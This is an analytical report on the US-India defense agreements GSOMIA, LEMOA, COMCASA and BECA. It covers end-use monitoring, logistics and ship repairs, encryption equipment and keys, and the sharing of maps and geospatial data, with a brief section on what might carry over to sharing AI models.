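GSOMIA relies heavily on the recipient's promises, but American law adds physical checks for weapons and other equipment. The Arms Export Control Act requires the US government to monitor end use, with reasonable assurance that buyers are keeping their promises on use, transfer and security. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry program monitors equipment that the government sells. The State Department's Blue Lantern program covers exports that companies make under license, and many of its checks take place before delivery, to confirm that the buyer is genuine.

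The amount of checking depends on the item. American officials posted to the buyer's country look at most equipment in the course of other work. For especially sensitive items, such as Javelin missiles and night-vision devices, they check serial numbers against their records and inspect where the items are stored.

Before 2009 India and the United States had to argue about these terms sale by sale. That year they agreed on standing terms. Rosen and Jackson write that the arrangement provides for monitoring and bars India from passing items on, whether India bought them from the US government or from a company with an export license. India thus accepted a general duty to allow the kind of checks it had resisted on its leaders' aircraft only a year earlier.

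India would not accept American inspectors on its bases. An inspector who came to count missiles could also see which units were there, how ready they were and what Russian equipment they had. The compromise P. K. Ghosh described kept inspectors away from the bases, so India would have to present the equipment somewhere else.

Under this arrangement, Washington could tell Congress that India was subject to monitoring, and New Delhi could tell its critics that no foreigner would inspect an Indian base. But the compromise makes the checks less informative. If India brings a missile to an agreed place, an American official can read the serial number and confirm that India still has it. The official learns much less about how India normally guards the missile, and almost nothing about how India plans to use it.

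Even a limited check of this kind is useful for missiles, because India could not show an inspector a missile it had given away. It would be much less useful for a document or computer file, which India could still show intact after someone had copied it.

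## LEMOA: supplies and repairs by consent each time

LEMOA covers supplies such as fuel, food and spare parts. These are less sensitive than missiles, and a visiting force usually uses them up quickly, so the agreement is mostly about permission and payment. Manohar Parrikar, who signed it for India, said it would make joint exercises and disaster relief easier, according to AIN's *India Signs Defense Logistics Pact with U.S* (2016).

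### From request to settlement

LEMOA's text is confidential, but Rosen and Jackson describe how American logistics agreements normally work. Suppose an American patrol aircraft needs fuel at an Indian air station during a joint exercise. Officials may have arranged supplies for the whole exercise in advance, or they can handle this request separately. The American regional military command or one of the American armed services usually deals with India directly.

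Under LEMOA, India can then agree or decline. If it agrees, its personnel refuel the aircraft and record the cost. The United States owes the same price the Indian forces pay for that fuel. An ordinary government arms sale costs the buyer more because the price must also cover transport, administration and most development costs.

The United States can settle the debt by paying cash, returning the same amount of fuel, or providing something else of equal value. If the fuel cost $80,000, for example, and an American ship later gave an Indian ship $60,000 worth of spare parts, the United States would still owe $20,000. The two sides reconcile their accounts once a year and try to balance them in goods so that they pay little or no cash.

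The Indian Navy and the US Defense Logistics Agency did not need LEMOA for fuel, because they had renewed their separate fuel agreement in 2015. Rosen and Jackson think this may explain why nobody hurried to finish LEMOA, which extended the same kind of exchange to a much wider range of supplies.

### What LEMOA covers, and when

The announcement of August 2016, which Indian Defence Review reproduced, lists these supplies and services:

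- food, water, clothing and billeting (places to sleep);
- fuel, oils and lubricants;
- transportation, port services and storage;
- spare parts, repair, maintenance and calibration;
- medical, communication and training services.

The American statute behind LEMOA also lists ammunition, the use of facilities, and "base operations support", along with any construction that such support requires. The Indian announcement's list leaves out all three. Indian negotiators may have had them removed because they are the items most likely to alarm critics who feared American bases. But the announcement introduces its list with "include", so the agreement itself could cover more.

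The announcement also limits the occasions for supplies and repairs to authorized port visits, joint exercises, joint training, and humanitarian assistance and disaster relief. India has already approved the visit or exercise in these cases, so a request for supplies should be fairly routine. Anything else, such as an aircraft on an independent patrol, needs a separate decision.

### The record of use

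Neither government publishes a list of LEMOA transactions, so the record comes from news reports and officials' remarks. The best-known case is from 2020, when India let an American P-8 patrol aircraft refuel in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands during the standoff with China that followed the Galwan clash. The islands lie near the Strait of Malacca, one of the main shipping routes between the Indian and Pacific Oceans, and India has a joint command of its army, navy and air force there. According to Paul, India had previously refused to let the United States use the islands' aviation facilities for logistics because it did not want to expose such an important location to a foreign military.

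India thus kept control of access and still helped when doing so suited both countries. In 2020 India had its own reasons to want American aircraft watching the Chinese navy, so the case does not show how India would respond to a request that served only American interests.

Joint exercises probably account for much more of LEMOA's everyday use. In September 2026, about 600 American personnel trained with a similar number of Indians in Uttarakhand and Rajasthan for 13 days, according to Open Magazine's *India-US defence ties* (2026). American F-35 fighters then joined an air exercise at Jodhpur, the aircraft's first exercise in India. Visiting forces of this size need beds, meals, fuel and transport, all of which LEMOA covers.

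There is less public evidence of Indian forces using American supplies. Rosen and Jackson say LEMOA lets American forces resupply Indian ships in transit or on port visits. Indian ships have had opportunities to use it. In remarks quoted in WebIndia123's *US Navy ship completes repair, overhaul at Chennai shipyard* (2026), Vice Admiral Pat Hannifin, commander of the US 7th Fleet, said that in late 2026 an Indian vessel had operated with the aircraft carrier USS George Washington and India had taken part in the Malabar naval exercise in Japan. He did not say who had supplied whom.

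### Ship repairs near Chennai

The most visible American use of Indian facilities is at Kattupalli, near Chennai, in a shipyard owned by the private engineering company Larsen & Toubro (L&T). Defense ministry officials said that India had proposed the arrangement at the 2+2 meeting of April 2022 (Shukla, *A first, US naval ship Charles Drew arrives in Indian shipyard*). The first ship arrived that August for 11 days of maintenance (Hull-Ryde 2022, *U.S. Navy's Military Sealift Command Conducts Maintenance in India*).

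| Ship | Type | At Kattupalli |
|---|---|---|
| USNS Charles Drew | Dry cargo ship | August 7–17, 2022 |
| USNS Matthew Perry | Supply ship | March 2023 |
| USNS Salvor | Rescue and salvage ship | July 2023 |
| USNS Charles Drew | Dry cargo ship | December 2024 |
| USNS Wally Schirra | Dry cargo and ammunition ship | November 20–December 5, 2026 |

American officials count four ships and Indian officials count five visits. The numbers differ because the Charles Drew came twice. All four ships belong to the Military Sealift Command, which carries supplies for the US Navy and provides other support at sea. L&T has not yet repaired an American destroyer or submarine.

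Paul places these repairs under LEMOA by describing the US Navy's Master Ship Repair Agreements with Indian shipyards as part of it. This is probably wrong, because LEMOA is between two armed forces, while each repair agreement is between the US Navy and one shipyard. The National Maritime Foundation's *Assessing India-US "Master Ship Repair Agreements" (MSRAs)* lists three, with L&T and Mazagon Dock in 2023 and Cochin Shipyard in April 2024. L&T qualified after the Navy assessed its yard, according to FORCE's *L&T Signs Master Ship Repair Agreement with the US Navy*. The American consul general in Chennai traced L&T's agreement to the ministers' meeting of 2022 and did not mention LEMOA.

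Shipyards in other countries can earn the same qualification. The South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean did so in July 2024, according to Marine Link's *South Korea's Hanwha Ocean Awarded First US Navy Repair Contract* (2024). Its first US Navy job was repairing the Wally Schirra, the ship that came to Chennai two years later. A qualified yard is eligible for work, but the Navy still has to award it a contract for the job.

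The Chennai repairs are therefore commercial work, and LEMOA's pricing rule presumably does not apply to them. LEMOA could cover any fuel or port services the Indian Navy provided during a visit. But the repairs are not good evidence of how LEMOA works, and counting them as LEMOA transactions would overstate how much the two militaries have used it.

Repairs also depend on Indian consent, since India controls who enters the country. No American ship came for repairs between December 2024 and November 2026. USNS Wally Schirra was the first to arrive under a revised procedure for crew members' entry and exit, according to Free Press Journal's *US Navy's USNS Wally Schirra Arrives At Chennai's Kattupalli Shipyard For Repairs* (2026). Officials from the foreign, home and defense ministries, among others, had to agree on that procedure. Immigration rules may have contributed to the two-year gap,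 though the ministry's account gives no reason for it.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Four days later an American submarine sank the Iranian frigate IRIS Dena off Sri Lanka. Many Indians wondered whether their government had helped the Americans find the frigate, because it had just taken part in a naval exercise that India hosted at Visakhapatnam.

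At about the same time, Douglas Macgregor, a retired US Army colonel, told an American television channel that the US Navy was having to "fall back on India and Indian ports". India's foreign ministry called the claim fake. Officials said Washington had not asked for logistical help with the war, according to StratNews Global's *Reports Of U.S. Using Indian Ports To Hit Iran Are Fake, False*. Government sources quoted in The Tribune's *India 'rejects' reports of role in US strike on Iranian warship* also denied that India had helped locate the frigate. They said the logistics and communications agreements "do not kick in automatically and have not been invoked".

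Later in March, a different rumor spread that the United States had sought permission under LEMOA to launch bombing raids from western India. The ministry denied it too, according to IANS's *Govt debunks claims of US seeking Delhi's nod to use Indian territory*.

If the officials were right, neither country invoked LEMOA in the weeks after the attack, and India had no request to refuse. The Indian government was arguing with its critics, not with Washington. The denials come from one side and partly from unnamed officials, but they are credible about ports because an American warship in an Indian harbor is hard to hide. A refueling at sea or at a remote airfield would be easier to conceal.

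The war did not show whether India would let American forces use its ports if Washington asked. American commanders may not have needed the ports, or they may have decided not to ask because they expected an embarrassing refusal. India was trying to stay on good terms with both sides. On March 1 it gave three Iranian ships permission to dock, which Iran had requested the day before, according to The Wire's *Iran sought permission for three ships to dock at Indian ports*.

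### Does LEMOA give the United States bases?

Some of the confusion about bases comes from press coverage of LEMOA. At the signing, Parrikar and his American counterpart, Ashton Carter, both ruled out military bases, according to NTV's *India, US sign military logistics agreement* (2016). Rediff's *India, US sign agreement to enable forces to use each other's base* (2016) still used "base" in its headline, although the article was about repairs and supplies. Six years later, Shukla's report on the Charles Drew described the Chennai shipyard as the option of a "third base", after Diego Garcia and Singapore.

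Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean, is a useful comparison because it is a base where the United States and Britain permanently keep forces. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports that Iran fired ballistic missiles at it on March 20, 2026. LEMOA gives the United States no territory, permanent garrison or standing right of entry in India. American ships and aircraft come for an agreed purpose and then leave, so the charge that LEMOA gives the United States a base in India is false in the narrow sense.

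Critics have a better case on storage, which LEMOA covers and which the US embassy had in mind for Indian ports and airfields in 2005. Under the 2016 announcement, the United States could store equipment for an exercise or a relief operation, but would need India's separate approval to leave it there afterward. A future Indian government could grant that approval without changing the agreement, and LEMOA would then make the longer-term storage easier to manage.

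Repeated access could also give the United States some of the benefits of a base. Paul argues that Indian dockyards would be valuable in a conflict with China because ports in Japan and Australia would be at greater risk. But the US Navy can't rely on Indian dockyards in its war plans if India may refuse access during a crisis. Repairing American warships during a war could make Indian ports targets.

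Consent matters even where the United States has bases. During the Iran war, it asked Britain for permission to launch strikes from British bases, and Britain agreed to operations against the missile sites that threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. American forces and equipment were already at some of those bases, whereas in India the United States would have needed permission to bring them in as well.

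### What could carry over to AI

LEMOA's most useful feature for AI is that it sets a standing procedure but leaves each request to be decided separately. The United States and India could agree in advance on who may ask to use an AI model, who answers and how to charge for it, and still be free to refuse any particular use. This would suit temporary needs, such as hosted access during a joint exercise or a disaster. Given India's concern for continuity of supply, it would work much less well for a system that Indian forces relied on every day.

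LEMOA's approach to secrecy would not carry over to sensitive AI, because the agreement appears to contain little about it. Nothing on the published list is secret in itself, and the American statute bars forces from lending each other "significant military equipment", a legal category of more sensitive arms. Fuel is used up, so the supplier has to decide again the next time an aircraft needs it. Model weights are not, so if the United States handed them over under a procedure like LEMOA's, the recipient could keep using them without another American approval.

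## COMCASA: encrypted equipment, keys and the promise of no cut-off

COMCASA gives India access to American communications security (COMSEC), meaning the equipment, secret keys and handling rules that keep military communications unreadable to outsiders. In return, India has to protect what it receives. An encrypted radio can stay in service for decades, whereas a ship burns the fuel it receives under LEMOA within days or weeks, so COMCASA has to deal with what happens after delivery.

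The text of COMCASA is confidential, but the Pentagon has published its procedures for selling encrypted equipment to countries outside NATO. Together with South Korea's 2008 agreement, these procedures give a fairly good idea of how a device reaches India and what India may do with it.

### Why a lost radio stops working

An encryption device scrambles a message using a key, which is a long secret number. The receiving device needs a matching key to unscramble the message, even if the two devices are identical.

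Losing a device is less dangerous when its key is kept separately. The Pentagon's rules, in DSCA's *Command, Control, Communications, Computer, Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (C4ISR) and Communications Security* (2020), treat a device without a key as unclassified but still controlled, and normally forbid shipping a device with its key loaded. Someone who stole a device without its key in transit could study the hardware but couldn't use it to read messages.

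Militaries also replace their keys at set intervals. If a hostile navy recovered a radio with the current key inside from a crashed Indian patrol aircraft, it could read whatever the network had sent under that key. The network's managers would then issue a new key to everyone else, which would make the captured radio useless, whereas a stolen copy of an AI model's weights would keep working.

This routine gives a lot of power to whoever issues the keys. If the United States issued the keys for an Indian radio and then stopped, the radio would lose access to the network at the next key change, without anyone switching it off. The two governments have not disclosed who issues the keys for India's equipment or how often those keys change.

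### From approval to destruction

The process of releasing encryption equipment to another country starts inside the US government. According to DSCA, normally either an American regional command must need secure communications with that country, or the release must serve a foreign policy aim. The country's wish to communicate with American forces is not a good enough reason, and neither is the sale of a weapon that uses the equipment.

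American officials then need two approvals. The first, a "release in principle", lets them discuss particular products in detail with the other country. The second, a "release in specific", names the devices and usually the quantity. For a few products, such as the hand-held loaders that put keys into radios, Washington can give a country general approval with no limit on quantity.

India probably doesn't own the encryption equipment it pays for. NATO members, Australia and New Zealand receive title to the encryption equipment they buy through the Pentagon. For other countries, the US government keeps title, in line with its agreement with each of them. COMCASA could contain a different rule, but none of the Indian officials who briefed reporters claimed to have negotiated one.

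Each side appoints a COMSEC custodian, an official who answers for an account of devices and keys. The American custodian sends the device in tamper-evident packaging with no outside label revealing the contents. The receiving custodian signs and returns a form within 48 hours. From then on, the records show whose account the device belongs to. Custodians handle keys in much the same way. They record each key's arrival, store the key, issue it for loading and destroy it when it expires.

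American custodians, paid by the buyer through the arms sale, then monitor the equipment, whereas NATO members monitor their own. The limits of the Americans' access are less clear. A standard sale clause in DSCA's *Communications Security (COMSEC) Equipment End Use Monitoring (EUM)* (2005) requires the buyer to show its devices and inventory records when the United States asks, but rules out a full audit of the buyer's COMSEC account and any inspection of its keys. If Indian contracts still include this wording, an American could confirm that India has a particular radio but could not inspect the keys India holds.

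These checks could conflict with India's refusal to allow American inspectors on its bases. ThePrint's *India, US sign landmark military communications secrecy pact at historic meeting* reports that both the standard communications text and the 2009 monitoring agreement require American officials to enter Indian military stations and board Indian aircraft or ships to install and inspect equipment. P. K. Ghosh's account of the 2009 agreement contradicts this. India can bring a missile to an inspector, but for a radio installed in an aircraft, it would have to remove the radio, fly the aircraft somewhere else or let the inspector onto the base. Neither government has explained which India does.

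When a device wears out, DSCA's rules require India to send it back through the arms sales system. A facility approved by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-making and code-breaking agency, then destroys it.

### The South Korean terms

The United States and South Korea signed their agreement on October 27, 2008, and the U.S. Department of State published it with its annexes in *Defense communications* (2012). Much of it is more routine than the Indian debate suggests. Rosen and Jackson found that published agreements of this type concentrate on written technical standards, such as message formats and procedures for managing changes to equipment. Without common standards, an update on one side could break the connection.

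The more sensitive terms are often in annexes or separate documents, which the two countries can include or leave out depending on how closely they cooperate. USFK's *International Agreements*, a regulation of the American forces in South Korea, describes a 1993 understanding that required the two governments to conclude another memorandum before the United States could release specific COMSEC equipment.

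COMCASA probably works in a similar way. An Indian official told ThePrint that it was "platform-specific", which suggests separate terms for each type of aircraft or ship. Rosen and Jackson also distinguish these agreements from the information-security agreements that the NSA negotiates for access to secure networks. India's signature in 2018 therefore made it eligible for American equipment, but it still needed further approvals before receiving any particular radio.

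### What Indian aircraft flew without

Livefist's *5 Key Technologies Denied To India On US-built Aircraft Before COMCASA* names five items that India could not get before 2018 for its three large American types, the C-130J and C-17 transports and the P-8I maritime patrol aircraft:

| Equipment | Purpose |
|---|---|
| SINCGARS | Combat radio for encrypted voice and data |
| KV-119 | Transponder that identifies an aircraft as friendly |
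| ANDVT | Secure voice terminal for connections with little capacity |
| KY-58 | Module that encrypts voice traffic to and from aircraft and vehicles |
| AN/ARC-210 | Family of aircraft radios for voice and data |

The P-8I also lacked Link 16 and the older Link 11, military data networks that let aircraft and ships see each other's positions and the targets each has found. If an Indian crew found a submarine during an exercise, the submarine's position would not appear automatically on an American destroyer's screen, and the crew could not discuss it on the Americans' secure voice network. Rosen and Jackson note that lacking these data networks also cut the P-8I off from other countries in the region that used them.

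India filled the gaps with its own equipment. ThePrint reports that India used its own secure systems to keep the C-130J in touch with the commandos it carries into hostile territory. The 15 Chinook and 22 Apache helicopters that India had on order in 2018 were also due to arrive without the American systems.

Accounts differ on how much the missing equipment mattered. A defense official told The Hindu that the P-8I was operating "at limited capacity". Ghosh, whom Rosen and Jackson quote, thought the air force was right that its aircraft would manage well enough, because the missing items mainly helped them communicate with American forces. Both views are plausible, since the P-8I worked for India's own purposes but was poorly suited to a joint search. Livefist credits it with a key role in watching Chinese forces during the 2017 standoff at Doklam, in Bhutan, when it still had none of the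 restricted equipment.

The standoff may also have made India more willing to sign. According to Livefist, the United States shared intelligence on Chinese troop movements at the time, and this overcame India's remaining reservations about COMCASA.

### What India gained

The clearest gain was fuller access to CENTRIXS, the Combined Enterprise Regional Information Exchange System, which American forces use to communicate with partners. It carries text messages and web pages between ships and headquarters, while Link 16 shares target positions. Indian ships had already borrowed portable CENTRIXS sets for exercises, but American personnel took them away afterward. The Diplomat's *What the Recently Concluded US-India COMCASA Means* says these sets offered only some of the system's features.

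With permanent sets, Indian ships could use CENTRIXS whenever both navies wanted to. Indian officers told The Hindu that the main attraction was information. The US Navy has many ships and aircraft in the Indian Ocean, and if India could see their data, it could send its own patrols elsewhere. Dhruva Jaishankar, then at Brookings India, said in StratPost's *2+2* that a more basic benefit was that the two militaries would no longer have to coordinate over WhatsApp.

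Access to CENTRIXS still depends on both governments. An Indian officer told The Hindu that both sides have to verify particular codes or keys before anyone can communicate or see information. That lets India block a connection it doesn't want, but it presumably lets the United States do the same.

COMCASA did not automatically give India Link 16 either. DSCA lists the common Link 16 terminal among products that may need approvals beyond the usual ones for encryption. Industry sources told StratPost that upgrades to the P-8I were now possible, but they expected no windfall. India would still have to check that any new radio worked with the rest of its fleet, much of which is Russian. An Indian aircraft with only American radios might be able to communicate with an American destroyer but not with an Indian fighter.

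Drones were the most immediate prospect. The MQ-9 Guardian that Washington had offered the Indian Navy would have lacked the systems that made it worth buying, according to StratPost. Smith (2017), in *COMCASA*, expected the agreement to let India have the drone with its restricted equipment, including satellite navigation that resists jamming and false signals. (The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, dates the article 2017, but it describes the signing in September 2018.)

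Such navigation equipment would be useful even if India never operated alongside American forces. But COMCASA alone was not enough to secure it, because DSCA does not count military GPS receivers as COMSEC and puts them through a separate approval process. The agreement may therefore have removed a political obstacle rather than the last legal one.

In August 2026 India's defense ministry signed a contract with General Atomics to lease two drones of this family, MQ-9B Sea Guardians, for the navy, according to IANS's *US welcomes India’s defence contract for MQ-9B drone lease* (2026). The lease is consistent with what Smith expected, though it doesn't show which American communications equipment the drones carry.

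### The assurances India reported

Indian officials knew that critics would call COMCASA intrusive, so when India signed it, they anonymously described several protections to reporters. Almost everything the public knows about these assurances comes from the Indian side.

| Assurance | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| India has full access to the equipment, with no disruptions | The Hindu and ThePrint, from Indian officials |
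| The United States can't "turn off" encrypted systems while the agreement is valid | Smith, who gives no source |
| Nobody may pass on data from these systems without India's consent | The Hindu, from an Indian official; Smith says much the same |
| India has no duty to buy American systems | The Hindu and ThePrint, from Indian officials |
| The agreement lasts ten years from September 6, 2018 | The Hindu, ThePrint, Livefist and Smith |
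| Six months' notice ends it | Smith |

The term is well established, because several outlets reported it independently and nobody had much reason to invent it. The claim that India doesn't have to buy American equipment is also easy to believe, since other countries' agreements of this type don't require purchases. The evidence for the notice period is weaker, because it comes from Smith alone. Smith doesn't specify who may give notice, though in agreements like this either side usually can.

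The promise of no disruption matters most to India because the United States has cut off its arms supplies before. How much it protects India depends on what counts as a disruption. Smith's phrase "turn off" suggests a remote switch, and a ban on using one would help little if Washington could withhold the next set of keys instead. The officials' phrase, "no disruptions", is broader and could cover keys, repairs and spare parts. If the confidential text mentions only equipment, the promise is much weaker than Indian officials implied.

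Even a broad promise would last only as long as the agreement. If Smith is right about the notice period, Washington could end COMCASA at the start of a crisis and would owe India about six more months of service. That would be enough for a short war like those of 1965 and 1971, which each ended within two months, but not for a long dispute like the one over India's 1998 nuclear tests, when American sanctions stayed in force until after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

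India would also have few ways to enforce the promise. The Pentagon's standard agreements waive claims and leave disputes to negotiation, according to Rosen and Jackson. India could retaliate by buying its next aircraft from another supplier, and the US fear of losing those sales is probably a better guarantee than anything in the agreement.

The assurance about data has a gap too. The rule, as quoted by The Hindu, bars disclosing or transferring the data to "any person or entity" without India's consent. This would stop the United States from giving Pakistan the position of an Indian ship, but it would not clearly stop American forces from acting on information India had already shared with them. So the rule would not have prevented the kind of help India denied giving in the sinking of the Iranian frigate.

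### Could the equipment expose Indian communications?

Indian critics' more basic objection was that no country should trust another to make its codes. Ghosh argued that Indian forces were unlikely to fight alongside Americans and would do better with their own equipment for encrypted voice and data. Other critics feared that American personnel would load the keys and maintain the devices, leaving India dependent on them throughout an aircraft's life. They also pointed out that an eavesdropper who couldn't read the messages could still gradually learn how Indian forces fight from a record of who contacted whom and when.

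The fear that Americans would control every key may be overstated. DSCA can release three kinds of key loader without limits on quantity, so some foreign forces evidently load keys themselves. The list of those countries is not public, and India may not be on it. A country that loads its own keys may also still depend on the NSA to produce new ones.

The most common worry was that data could leak to Pakistan, which flies American F-16s. ThePrint found deep concern in the Indian military that this could happen through shared American systems, despite assurances from Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer. Rosen and Jackson reply that the United States can separate its data feeds by country, and the design of CENTRIXS gives this some independent support. According to The Hindu, the US Navy describes CENTRIXS as a collection of separate networks, or "enclaves", for different coalitions, so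 India and Pakistan could both use it without being on the same network.

The United States, however, can see the traffic on both sides. Technical separation would prevent an accidental leak to Pakistan, but if an American official decided to pass something on, only the consent rule would protect India, and India would probably never find out.

The reply is even weaker on surveillance by the United States itself. India could suspend its data links, as Rosen and Jackson suggest, but that would stop only the information it sends deliberately. A device could still contain a hidden weakness or transmit data without its user's knowledge.

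India would find it very hard to rule this out. The NSA approves the design, the United States normally keeps ownership, and American custodians monitor the equipment. Indian engineers could listen for unexpected transmissions, but a weakness in the encryption might not produce any. American officials can't easily prove that the equipment is clean without showing India the designs they are trying to protect. Nor can they be sure that India has never studied a device or copied data from its screen, because their inventory checks can only confirm that the device is still there.

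Since neither government can settle these doubts by inspection, India's best protection is to limit what it sends through American equipment. It can use American radios to talk to American forces and keep its own systems for everything else. The Indian-made equipment on the P-8I makes this practical. If a CENTRIXS terminal has no connection to the Indian Navy's own network, a flaw in the terminal exposes only what the crew types into it and what it can pick up nearby.

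The drawback is that someone has to copy information from one system to the other by hand, which is slow. DSCA describes devices that would connect the two automatically and filter out unauthorized messages and malicious files. The NSA has to test and certify these devices before a foreign buyer can have one. If India installed one, the worry about American access to its own secure network would become much more serious, because American-approved equipment would control the connection between the two systems.

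The risk of surveillance is therefore a good reason for India not to use American encryption for its internal communications. India could still use it to communicate with American forces, since it already has to trust the United States with whatever it chooses to tell them.

### Renewal before September 2028

It is unclear whether the two governments have started discussing an extension of COMCASA. The Military Cooperation Group, where senior officers from both countries meet, would be a natural place to do so. The group last met in New Delhi on November 17 and 18, 2026, and discussed subjects including cybersecurity, specialized defense technologies and operational logistics, according to India New England News' *India, US Strengthen Military Cooperation With Focus on Cybersecurity and Advanced Technologies* (2026).

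Both countries have good reasons to extend the agreement. India would keep equipment that its ships and aircraft already use, and the United States would keep a secure connection to the largest navy in the region. Extending the existing text would also be much easier than negotiating the original was.

India's bargaining position is worse than it was in 2018, though. Then it could refuse to sign and keep using its own radios. Now a lapse would probably end the promise of no disruption and leave the United States owning the devices. India would need either an extension or a separate arrangement for the equipment it already has, and it would be safer to negotiate one well before the final six months.

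## BECA: sharing map and satellite data in graded amounts

According to Paul, BECA covers maps, charts, commercial and other unclassified imagery, and geodetic, geophysical, magnetic and gravity data, along with technical help. A good map stays useful for years after delivery, unlike an encrypted radio, which needs new keys to keep working on a network.

Geodetic data define the reference system that gives each point on the ground its coordinates. Two maps with different reference systems can give the same hilltop slightly different coordinates, which is dangerous if one army's observer is directing another army's gunners. Magnetic data help correct compasses. Commentators connect BECA with missiles mainly because of the less obvious uses of gravity and elevation data.

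### Why missiles need gravity and elevation data

Many missiles and aircraft rely partly on inertial navigation. Sensors measure the vehicle's acceleration, and a computer adds up the measurements to work out its speed and then its position. An enemy cannot jam this system because it needs no outside signal. But the sensors do not register gravity, so the computer has to add its effect using a stored model.

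Gravity varies slightly from place to place, and mountains and dense rock can pull a missile sideways. The missile's stored gravity model might omit a sideways pull of 0.001 meters per second squared, about one ten-thousandth of normal gravity. If that pull stays constant, the position error after *t* seconds is ½ × 0.001 × *t*², or 45 meters after five minutes. The real error could be smaller, because the pull changes along the route and local variations weaken with height. Satellite navigation can also correct much of the error while the signal lasts.

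Some cruise missiles find their position by measuring the height of the ground below and matching it to stored elevations. Elevation data also affects how accurately an analyst can turn a satellite photograph into coordinates. If the satellite views a gun position at 45 degrees from the vertical and the analyst's figure for the ground's height is 30 meters too high, the calculated position will be about 30 meters off.

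India can get basic gravity and elevation data without BECA. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the American partner in these agreements, publishes a global gravity model with detail down to about nine kilometers. Elevation data with points about 30 meters apart have been public for most of the world since the mid-2010s. BECA would therefore improve Indian missiles only if Washington supplied better data. The Geopolitics adds that a missile's navigation system must be able to use the data. Paul expects BECA to improve the accuracy of India's ballistic missiles significantly, which is possible but unproven.

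The benefit for aircraft is better documented. Rosen and Jackson report that the lack of an agreement had restricted which navigation and flight-management systems India could buy for its C-17, C-130J and P-8I aircraft.

### One agreement, many small arrangements

BECA leaves the details to separate arrangements between the NGA and its Indian counterparts. Based on South Korea's 2010 agreement, Rosen and Jackson expected each arrangement to cover a particular dataset or feed, shared either once or semi-permanently. One arrangement might supply maps for an exercise, and another might supply the data a weapon system needs. Neither side pays royalties or license fees.

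Latvia's *Basic Exchange and Cooperative Agreement* with the NGA, from the mid-2000s, gives more detail, and its full text is on the Latvian legal website Likumi.lv. Latvia belongs to NATO, so India's terms may differ. But the Latvian list of items to exchange closely matches Paul's list for India, including the phrase "in printed or digital formats", which suggests that both came from the same American template.

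Suppose India wanted American elevation data for part of Ladakh, on its disputed border with China. Under the Latvian model, the two sides would first sign an annex for that type of data, setting out its purpose, each side's responsibilities and the rules on use and release. An appendix would then list the exact items and the number of copies. Authorized officials can add annexes and appendices without renegotiating the main agreement, so ministers would not have to approve each dataset.

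India could share the data with other central government bodies and with contractors legally bound to protect it. Sharing it with anyone else would normally require written American consent. An Indian company making charts for the army could therefore use the data for that job, but not in a commercial navigation app.

The usual terms also provide for visits by project staff. Rosen and Jackson expected Indian personnel to be able to train at the NGA's college. That training could be as valuable as some of the data, because an Indian analyst who learned to check and combine elevation measurements could apply the same methods to Indian satellite images.

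The Latvian terms separate what the NGA hands over routinely from what it releases only after a further decision:

| Item | Terms in Latvia's agreement |
|---|---|
| Basic elevation data for Latvia | Free and automatic |
| Basic elevation data for other areas | Free if available and releasable |
| More detailed elevation data | Considered if the Pentagon authorizes release |
| Mapping software | One free copy at the NGA's discretion, with no reverse engineering |
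| The software's source code | Case by case |
| Classified information | Excluded |

The basic data in the table have points about 90 meters apart. That is detailed enough to plan a route through a valley but too coarse to show a small ridge that could hide a gun. If India's agreement has similar grades, the important negotiations would be over the annexes, and signing BECA in 2020 would have settled only the procedure.

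### Maps or targeting intelligence?

Some accounts of BECA say it provides much more than this. The Geopolitics wrote when it was signed that India would get classified American data in real time. Paul also expects India to get telephone intercepts and information on Chinese troops and weapons along the border.

The claim about intercepts is almost certainly wrong. The U.S. Code provision behind BECA lets the NGA provide "mapping, charting, and geomatics data, supplies and services", which does not cover recorded telephone calls. American officials may well give India intercepts, but they would need some other legal authority to do it.

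It is less clear whether India's agreement covers classified satellite images. Latvia's agreement excludes all classified information, and Paul's list for India mentions only unclassified imagery. But *Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement*, from Land Portal, lists South Korea's 2010 agreement and Austria's under titles that refer to geospatial intelligence, and South Korea's partners to the deal were intelligence bodies. India's agreement may therefore cover more than Latvia's. Any classified images would still need GSOMIA's protection.

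The phrase "real time" has also caused confusion. Vikram Singh's remark to USIP about Tibet was about how quickly American officials could act. It does not mean that Indian commanders have a permanent feed from American satellites or can direct them.

South Korea's experience supports the more cautious reading. Yang reports in *Lee Jong-seop Visits US 5 Major Intelligence Agency NGA... Strengthening Korea-US Intelligence Cooperation* that the country's defense minister visited the NGA in November 2022, twelve years after South Korea signed its agreement, to discuss intelligence cooperation against North Korea. Even a treaty ally that hosts American troops had to raise the subject at a high level.

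### Intelligence on the Himalayan border

The standoff in Ladakh began in April and May 2020, at least five months before India signed BECA. The Carnegie Endowment reports that more than 100,000 Indian and Chinese troops were still deployed there over four years later. India needed to know where Chinese forces were gathering behind the mountains, and American satellites could help.

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who led American forces in the Indo-Pacific, confirmed to the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we have provided some information to India in that crisis", along with cold-weather clothing and other equipment.

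Davidson did not describe the information or mention BECA. Some of it may have reached India before the signing, since American officials could already share satellite information through a slower process. His testimony is good evidence that the two countries shared intelligence during the standoff, but not that they used BECA to do it.

A more dramatic claim concerns a clash on December 9, 2022, at Yangtse, in the Tawang sector of Arunachal Pradesh, at the eastern end of the border. India's defense minister, Rajnath Singh, told Parliament that Indian troops had stopped a Chinese attempt to change the status quo and forced the Chinese soldiers back, according to The Wire. The White House said it was glad to see some disengagement and encouraged both countries to use their existing channels.

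Three months later, the American outlet US News claimed that unprecedented intelligence-sharing by the US military had enabled India to repel the incursion and had caught the Chinese army off guard, according to a summary by Rediff (2023). US News also suggested that the setback had made Beijing reconsider its approach to seizing land along its borders. When reporters asked about the story on March 20, 2023, John Kirby, a White House national security spokesman, replied, "No, I can't confirm that."

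Kirby did not deny the basic claim, and American spokesmen often decline to discuss intelligence. The claim is plausible, since Davidson had already acknowledged sharing information during the same border dispute. It is much less plausible that anyone outside Beijing could know so soon whether one clash had changed Chinese strategy.

Even if the story is right, BECA may have been only one of the agreements involved. Indian commanders would have needed recent information on Chinese positions, which maps don't provide. BECA could have made it easier to decide to share images and given both sides a common set of coordinates. GSOMIA would have protected anything classified, and equipment supplied under COMCASA could have transmitted it quickly.

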